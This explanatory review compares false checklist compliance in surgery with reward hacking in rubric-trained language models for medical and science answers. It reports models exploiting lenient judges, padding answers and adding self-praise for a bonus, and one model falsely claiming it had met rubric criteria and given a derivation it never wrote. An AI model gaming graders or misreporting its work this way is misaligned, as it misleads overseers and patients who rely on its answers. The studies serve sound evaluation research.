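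Hospital records exaggerate how often surgical teams complete safety checklists, sometimes greatly. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, found that their hospital's records showed 100% compliance, while observers in the operating rooms found 3.5%. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the patients' records. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, from Patient Safety Solutions, describes a smaller gap at a US hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance. Audio recordings there showed a precisely executed checklist 73.6% of the time.

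*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) explains how such records come about. The researchers observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada. The province requires hospitals to report how often they use the checklist, and this hospital took its figure from an electronic form that nurses filled in. Nurses often ticked every box before the operation began. Once, all the boxes were already ticked while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Nurses agreed that the final discussion almost never took place, but its box was always ticked.

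The nurses did this partly because the hospital had a target of 100% for completed charts, and a nurse who left a box empty might have to correct it as an error weeks later. The form highlighted "yes" in red, and some nurses believed they could not answer "no". Surgeons generally led the checklist, so the nurses were vouching for something they had little power to enforce.

A false tick of this kind is like a judge crediting an answer for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Better observation can expose false ticks, and sometimes practice then improves. After Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and kept auditing in person, observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%.

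### Steps performed without attention

Observation is less useful when a team performs the step but nobody is listening. Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues (2020), in *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery*, tested whether teams at a German children's surgery department would notice errors in the time-out. With the parents' consent but without the team's knowledge, two senior surgeons sometimes said something false, such as naming the wrong side of the body or saying that a child with a drug allergy had none. The researchers randomly selected 120 of 1,800 operations over 16 months, along with the type of error for each, and recorded whether anyone objected before the surgeon's part of the time-out ended. If nobody did, the surgeon corrected the error before going on.

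| False statement about | Operations | Someone objected |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30 | 77% |
| Name | 15 | 67% |
| Site or side | 15 | 60% |
| Allergy | 14 | 50% |
| Type of operation | 16 | 44% |
| Age | 30 | 30% |

The researchers expected the teams to catch more than 90% of the errors, but the teams caught 54%. In all 120 operations, the team went through every element of the time-out, so an auditor checking compliance would have given every operation full marks, including the 55 in which no one challenged a false statement.

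The planted errors are a rough counterfactual test of the routine. They show that a spoken item can have no visible effect even when everyone follows the procedure. Some people who stayed silent may have noticed the error but been reluctant to contradict a senior surgeon. Anaesthesiologists, who don't report to the surgeon, made 64% of the objections, while residents made 6% and medical students 1%. Others may have missed an age that was off by a year or two, or thought it unimportant. The samples for the more dangerous errors are small, so the 95% confidence interval for allergies is wide, from 23% to 77%.

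The result also does not show that time-outs made anyone less attentive, because the study had no measurements from before the department adopted them. A team that never reads the details aloud has no chance to catch a mistake in them, so catching half the errors may be better than having no checklist, even if it is far less than one would expect from the compliance figures.

### Effects on patients

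The first results for patients came from the WHO's own study at eight hospitals. After they adopted the checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), compared about 109,000 procedures before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths includes a reduction in the odds of up to about 20%, but not one as large as the WHO study found.

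Other studies have had mixed results. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) describes SURPASS, a longer checklist that also covers care before and after surgery. Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients at hospitals that introduced it and did not change at comparison hospitals. A meta-analysis of seven studies with 37,339 patients, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, found fewer complications but no significant effect on deaths. A review of 25 studies, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, found that complications fell in poorer settings but found no clear benefit in developed countries.

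False ticking might explain Ontario's result. Its hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, and Lucian Leape of Harvard argued in an accompanying editorial that such figures were unlikely to be true, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only among those patients, by 77%. But teams probably skip items most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, so much of that difference may not be due to the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also consider whether the early studies overstated the benefit, since they lacked control groups and staff knew that researchers were watching.

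None of these outcome studies can distinguish ticking an item that wasn't done from doing it without attention, and how much each matters depends on the item. If the checklist reminds a team to give an antibiotic before the incision, the drug protects the patient even if no one was thinking about infection, but reading out an allergy protects the patient only if someone connects it with the drugs they are about to give.

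## A medical and science training study in which rubric scores rose and answers got worse

Training by rubric can fail when a judge credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or when an answer meets the criteria but is still poor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately. Three of the researchers, including Gunjal, had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

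### Two judges and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four separate runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge and the other a strong one, with everything else the same. The questions and rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria written by language models. As in the earlier study by Gunjal and colleagues, the researchers used GRPO with 16 answers to each question.

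The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with downloadable weights. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers again but took no part in the training. To choose the judges, the researchers compared several candidates with the panel's majority verdict on answers to 1,000 questions in each field:

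| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Gives credit wrongly | Withholds credit wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong judge scored 80, so it matched the experts' labels about as well as the panel members did, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But the answers in this check came from older versions of GPT-4, which had not been trained to score well with these judges. A judge that does well on ordinary answers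 may do worse on answers from a model that has been trained for days to get high scores from it.

### Credit that the panel rejected

As training goes on, the judge begins to credit criteria it did not credit before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members mark as unmet. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
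|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two in three of the new credits were undeserved. This share, the exploitation rate, was already high at the start, although the judge wrongly credited only about one criterion in ten overall. Chance may be part of the reason, because criteria that an answer has met all along never count as newly credited, while a verdict that flips from no to yes by mistake does. Slowing progress could also explain part of the rise, because once a model has made the easy improvements, chance flips will make up more of the remaining new credits. The exploitation rate alone therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the judge.

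The panel's scores are better evidence. In medicine, the model trained with the weak judge started at 0.25 on the panel's scale, reached 0.38 after 250 steps and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it rose to 31.9% and stayed close to that. So even training with the weak judge helped the model meet more criteria at first, but later training undid about a fifth of the gain on HealthBench.

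Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, but the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. All three models are small by current standards, and a more capable model might find more ways to mislead a judge or need them less.

A judge that is right about 80% of the time can still lead training astray. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Errors that a model can learn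 to trigger do far more damage. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of its problems, compared with 86% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly by planting known flaws in a judge. They added a bonus to the score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to produce the feature, and the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. With a bonus for self-praise, training on medical questions lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Without the bonus, the same training raised it to 47.4.

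Models also tended to exploit a flaw sooner when the irrelevant feature had often appeared in good answers early in training, though six cases are too few to establish a rule. Good medical answers usually name the important considerations, so training that reinforces good answers will also reinforce naming them. If the judge gives credit for naming a consideration without addressing its substance, the model already has the habit that earns this undeserved credit.

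### What the judges accepted by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described the judge's mistake in one sentence without mentioning medical or scientific content. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups, each with two subtypes.

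In the first group, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave full credit to answers that met only some of them. For example, it accepted a list of relevant examples when the criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each. In the second, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. In the third, the judge matched answers to the criterion too loosely, accepting a related concept or just the right general subject.

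Credit for being on topic made up 21.1% of the cases. In the example in the paper's appendix, the judge "matched on surface topic relevance instead of verifying the specific claim". The appendix examples are abstract because GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out the content, but a rubric item quoted elsewhere in the paper shows what such a mistake could look like. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. An answer that states only that pregnancy affects the blood should earn nothing, but a judge making this mistake would credit it for being on topic.

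In the second group, another 16.6% of the cases, the answer made the main claim but left out the rationale, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. In the appendix example, the judge checked that a recommendation was present but not that the answer explained why it was necessary. The same mistake could easily happen with a criterion in the bicarbonate rubric from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which requires an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. An answer that only says "start with a partial correction" should not meet it. The explanation would connect the danger of overcorrection to the dose, so a judge that gives the points without it removes the incentive to write that connection down.

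These two subtypes account for 37.7% of the wrongly credited criteria, so most of the judges' mistakes were of other kinds, such as overlooking a missing item in a list. A written rationale also doesn't prove that the reason influenced the recommendation, but a judge that requires one can at least make the model state how a consideration is supposed to matter.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, recorded a much cruder form of the same mistake. One science question required the derivation of a probability distribution in physics. A model trained on rubric rewards replied that it had first presented the count, then derived the distribution, and that it had met the rubric criteria, but it did not provide the derivation. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to an answer from a differently trained model that wrote out the formulas.

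Such claims were common by that stage of training. A search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to accept a claim of compliance as evidence, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The model's earlier training may explain some of this. Before reinforcement learning, it had learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. The other model had instead written its own text and received the larger model's guidance on it, and the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. The same judge and rubrics can therefore lead to very different amounts of reward hacking, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

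### Noticing when training stops helping

For developers who can't afford a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose another way to tell when a judge's scores no longer reflect answer quality. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much more probability it assigns to those answers with the rubric than without it. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, both were at their best at step 250.

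On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. So the untrained model could already produce most of the content the rubrics covered, and much of what it had to learn was what to include. That is useful to learn, but it is closer to learning what an examiner looks for than to learning medicine.

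The gap measures progress only towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it does not reflect problems the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

### Worse answers under a good judge

To look for such a decline, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical model from the strong-judge run on 500 questions. The three panel models graded each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Both gradings produced a majority for one of the two answers on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the majority favoured the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

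The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three graders gave the trained model higher scores for completeness and lower scores for overall quality. Overall quality fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one, by about 1 point instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, which came closest to a tie, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

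The trained model's medical answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086, so the results depend heavily on how the graders treat length. Language models do not generally penalize long answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five models favored answers with added padding, while Claude slightly favored the originals. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but cautions against assuming that this holds elsewhere.

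The instructions may matter more than any such bias. Mahmoud and colleagues told the graders who had no rubric to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is the opposite of what the rubrics encouraged. The 78.4% therefore reflects one particular standard, and graders with looser instructions might have judged the trained model less harshly. The researchers did not ask doctors or patients which answers they preferred.

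The fall in factual correctness is also hard to interpret, because the scale counts errors. An answer with no errors gets 7, one with one or two gets 5, and one with five or more gets 1. A model that writes three times as much at the same level of accuracy will make more errors and score lower. The researchers extracted the individual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight points in training. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). This suggests that the model became wordier without its individual claims becoming less reliable. Extra false claims can still harm a patient, but they are not evidence that the model's medical judgment declined.

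The researchers had the computing budget for only one training run in each of the four settings. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions, but not for variation between repeated training runs. Overall quality dropped in all four runs, so the decline is unlikely to be an accident, but the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

### What the rubrics gave points for

If the strong judge mostly applied the rubrics correctly, the rubrics themselves are an obvious suspect. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and criteria that demand correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. The first five rows of the table are presence criteria:

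| What the criterion asks for | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Listing particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Making a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Being verifiably correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
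| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gains were in safety disclaimers and topic mentions, probably the easiest criteria to meet. For many questions, a standard sentence about seeing a doctor is enough to meet the disclaimer criterion. The share of all presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the last two rows combined fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This supports the claim that rubrics give points for mention, but less strongly than the 90.2% figure suggests. More than half of that weight belongs to specific statements, such as the one about plasma volume, where naming the subject isn't enough. A criterion requiring a particular dose would probably also count as a specific statement, although it tests the recommendation itself. Because these specific statements carry so much weight, they account for almost half of the rise in the rubric score,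 while bare topic mentions account for only about 6%.

The shortage of penalties was partly deliberate. Li and colleagues trained with and without them, and the version without penalties scored higher on HealthBench, at 66.2 against 63.2. They attribute this to judges being poor at grading negative criteria. But by Mahmoud and colleagues' classification, 76.1% of HealthBench's own weight is on presence criteria, so the result that helped justify leaving out penalties came from a test that also gives most of its points for inclusion, though less so than the training set.

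Yes-or-no grading adds to the imbalance. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer gets a no whether it omits a fact or gets it wrong. A model that is unsure of a fact therefore loses nothing on that criterion by guessing, and gains the points if the guess is right. Only a separate criterion about correctness could penalize a wrong guess, and few of the criteria checked correctness.

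Mahmoud and colleagues call their analysis correlational. When they compared answers to the same question at different points in training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting more of the other criteria had almost no correlation with length (−0.01). They did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance, which would have shown whether the imbalance caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to additive scoring.

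When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell much less, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the difference, since the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the graders who rated quality saw no rubric. The answers to HealthBench questions also grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, which may be the simpler explanation.

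The graders assessed finished answers, and nobody ran a counterfactual test by changing a fact in a question to see whether the recommendation changed. The decision weights may therefore have fallen, risen or stayed the same. To find out, a tester could rewrite a question so that the patient's kidney function is too poor for the usual drug, then compare how often the untrained and trained models switch to another.

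## A clinical training study that changed only how the criteria were added up

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that their model's answers got worse because the rubrics left out many of the ways an answer can be bad. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Maoqi Liu, Junwei He and colleagues blame additive scoring instead. To test this, they kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how they converted the judge's verdicts into a reward.

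The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions and criteria from RubricHub, the collection used in the earlier study. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge from the Doubao family of models scored them. The researchers ran each main version with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

They then scored the trained models on two HealthBench measures. Rubric coverage is the share of points the answers earn on the full rubrics. Appropriateness is the same share calculated on only 34 criteria that reflect a consensus among HealthBench's physicians, such as whether an answer clearly refers an emergency or asks for missing information. According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 3,671 conversations have at least one of these as a positive criterion. Training used none of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not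 score answers during training, graded the answers for both measures.

Additive training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and scored the model every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

In one of the clearest examples, the whole message was "My baby has a fever." The model with additive training replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words. Two consensus criteria apply. One requires that a referral to emergency care not be so long or indirect that it "could distract the user from seeking care". The other requires the answer to include either questions about the facts that decide whether this is an emergency or advice for each likely situation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the long answer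 as meeting neither criterion, and an answer half as long, from a model trained with the researchers' own method, as meeting both.

### How extra points make up for a missed decision

The bicarbonate question showed that additive scoring can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one. A simpler case shows how grouping the criteria can reverse that order. Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner has hit his head and asks whether he can rest at home. He should go to hospital, because he may be bleeding inside his skull. An invented rubric gives 16 points:

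| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to hospital now | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding more likely | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions painkillers to avoid | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a follow-up appointment | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions ways to prevent falls | 2 | No | Yes |

Answer 2 explains the danger accurately and then tells him to rest at home. Under additive scoring it gets 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69, and Answer 1 gets 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63. Answer 2 scores higher because the three minor mentions are worth 6 points, more than it loses for the missing decision.

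Now put the first three criteria in one group, worth 10 points, and the last three in another, worth 6. A group earns its points only if an answer meets everything in it. Answer 1 still gets 0.63, but Answer 2 drops to 6 ÷ 16, or 0.38. In general:

grouped reward = (W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + … + Wₘdₘ) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ)

Each W is the sum of the rubric weights in one group, and each d is 1 if all the group's criteria hold and 0 otherwise.

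The two rules reward a model differently for adding a sentence. Under additive scoring, meeting a criterion with weight w adds w divided by the total, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Under the grouped rule, it adds the group's whole share of the points if the other criteria in the group are already met, and nothing otherwise. The average gain is therefore that share multiplied by the probability that the other criteria are met. For example, explaining the bleeding risk always earns 3 points under additive scoring, but earns nothing under the grouped rule unless the answer also includes sending the man to hospital.

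Grouping has drawbacks. An answer that says only "go to hospital now, because your blood thinner makes bleeding more likely" scores zero, below the dangerous Answer 2, because it lists no warning signs. Large groups also give a model little to learn from. If a group has eight criteria and an answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, meeting any given criterion changes the score only when the other seven are also met, which happens in one of every 128 answers on average.

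Liu and colleagues call their version ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves and what would make an answer fail. The judge then gives a single yes or no for each paragraph. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining the possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses a related weakness of plain sums by modelling which criteria depend on others.

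### Editing answers before training

The researchers also measured what each reward favoured before it had changed the model at all. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical training questions, edited them and scored them again. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
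| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

This counterfactual test of the scorer is the most direct evidence so far that a reward can rise just because an answer mentions something. The edited answer names one more item and is otherwise the same, so better reasoning can't explain its higher score. Mahmoud and colleagues had counted how much rubric weight goes to presence criteria, but that doesn't show how much an answer gains by naming something and saying no more about it.

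The 95% confidence interval for the 7.3 points runs from 5.9 to 8.7, well above the 1.1 points for rewording. Naming only the topic earned nothing, so an answer had to name a particular item. The test doesn't show whether the criteria required only a mention or the judge was too generous with criteria that required more, but a model in training would earn the points either way.

Deleting the key advice lowered the score by about as much as rewording raised it, so the deletion made almost no difference under additive scoring. Perhaps other sentences still implied the advice, or it had little weight among some 30 criteria. On these averages, an answer that lost its most important sentence but named one more item would score about six points higher.

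Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the additive reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as merely naming an item. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to write more of everything, including sound medical content, so only part of what it adds will be empty.

### Shorter answers, new weights and other controls

If additive scoring caused the fall, changing it should help and changing other things should not. These are the main results for the smaller model, averaged over three seeds:

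| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new rubric weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
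| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still be part of the problem. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group provides a better comparison. Its answers averaged 11,500 characters, almost as many as under additive scoring, and scored 36.3. Length alone therefore can't explain the ten-point difference between the two scoring methods.

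The new rubric weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalised unnecessary tests. In the invented rubric, raising the hospital criterion from 5 points to 7 would put Answer 1 ahead. In the study's rubrics, tripling the critical weights did not improve appropriateness, possibly because only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical and the model could still earn points from most of the others.

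A KL penalty discourages training from moving the model's word probabilities away from those of the untrained model. Weak penalties left appropriateness below 28. With the strongest penalty, appropriateness was 49.3, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points. ProRubric with a medium penalty balanced the two better, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Every reinforcement learning run that raised coverage left appropriateness below the untrained model's 54.1.

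Supervised training on answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on this measure, raising appropriateness to 66.3. So material selected with these rubrics is not harmful in itself. But this isn't a clean test of additive scoring, because the model was copying finished answers instead of searching for ways to score higher, and the training set mixed several fields. The supervised training also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

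The most informative versions are the two that kept every criterion word for word. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Showing the judge the whole list and asking for one score recovered slightly more, about as much as ProRubric. The three grouped runs ranged from 31.9 to 38.8, so the small differences among these methods may be due to chance. Since one overall score and partial credit worked as well as ProRubric, requiring everything in a group to hold probably isn't what helped. None of these versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

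Gunjal and colleagues had already found that one overall score trained a somewhat better model than a weighted sum. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares the two methods on a much larger medical model. After 200 steps, the model trained with additive scoring scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations, against 50.5 for the model trained with an overall score. But its answers were about twice as long, and after adjusting for length it scored 3.8 against 31.9. The team suggests that an overall score stops rising once meeting more criteria no longer changes the judge's assessment, while a sum rises with every criterion met. The comparison didn't measure appropriateness, but its results make it less likely that the problem is confined to small models.

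The scoring rule seems to matter less in evaluation than in training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, tried several ways of weighting and combining them to evaluate answers, and found no consistent improvement.

### How much depends on the judge

All three judges that scored appropriateness put the untrained model first and the additive one last among these four, but they disagreed about the size of the fall:

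| Judge | Untrained | Additive | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the training judge. Of the positive consensus criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet, Doubao-lite marked 27.5% as met for the untrained model and 44 to 46% after additive training. The model may have learned to write text that this family of judges credits too easily, in which case part of the 28-point fall comes from the judge's mistakes as well as the scoring rule.

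The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another, scoring 0.62 against their 0.65 on a balanced measure of accuracy. But physicians' agreement with one another is itself low. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about asking for context. The two verdicts on the baby's fever fall in these harder categories, so another doctor might reverse one of them. Random disagreement could hardly produce a 28-point fall across more than 3,000 conversations, but a consistent bias in the judge could. No physicians read the trained models' answers.

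The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the additive one, but they disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model by 132 to 64, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model by 162 to 40, with the remaining pairs tied. ProRubric did better than additive training on most of these measures, but it is unclear whether it improved on the untrained model.

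Each test scored a single reply. For the baby's fever, a good reply might ask the child's age, but the value of that question depends on what the model does with the answer. The study didn't continue the conversation or change a patient's details to see whether the advice changed, so it didn't measure decision weights. Exam results give a little indirect evidence about them. After additive training, the larger model's accuracy went from 69.0% to 68.9% on MedQA and from 42.9% to 49.8% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Even if its written advice changed, the model could still use the facts in a question to choose an answer about as well as before.

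### Why medicine fell most

Liu and colleagues trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the fields, they scored 200 answers in each on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show how much two edits raised the additive reward before training.

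| Field | Change with additive training | Change with ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The rewards for both edits were largest in medicine, where the answers also got worse the most. Dialogue offered a smaller reward for naming an item. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, because many criteria require a particular result or derivation. For example, one question in Gunjal and colleagues' science dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. To meet the essential criterion, a model has to say which solvent is better, not just name both.

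But the science reward still favoured extra material, and the trained model included it. Its answers were just as likely to address the main request, but the share without unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 percentage points. Two judge models disagreed about whether the answers were worse overall. In 300 comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model 262 times and the untrained one three times, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one by 151 to 15.

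Rewards for extra material can't explain why the trained model improved at writing, since adding substance was rewarded slightly more there than in dialogue. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing models may weave material into a piece instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. Extra detail may also suit a story better than an emergency referral. The rubrics differ too. Science questions have about seven criteria each, some with negative weights, while questions in the other fields have around 30, all positive. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

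### Two explanations for the decline

Liu and colleagues present additive scoring as an alternative to the explanation that rubrics leave important failures unspecified. They have the stronger kind of evidence because they changed the scoring rule and measured the result. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on correlations and proposed trying reweighting and targeted negative criteria next. But Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that additive scoring is only part of the cause.

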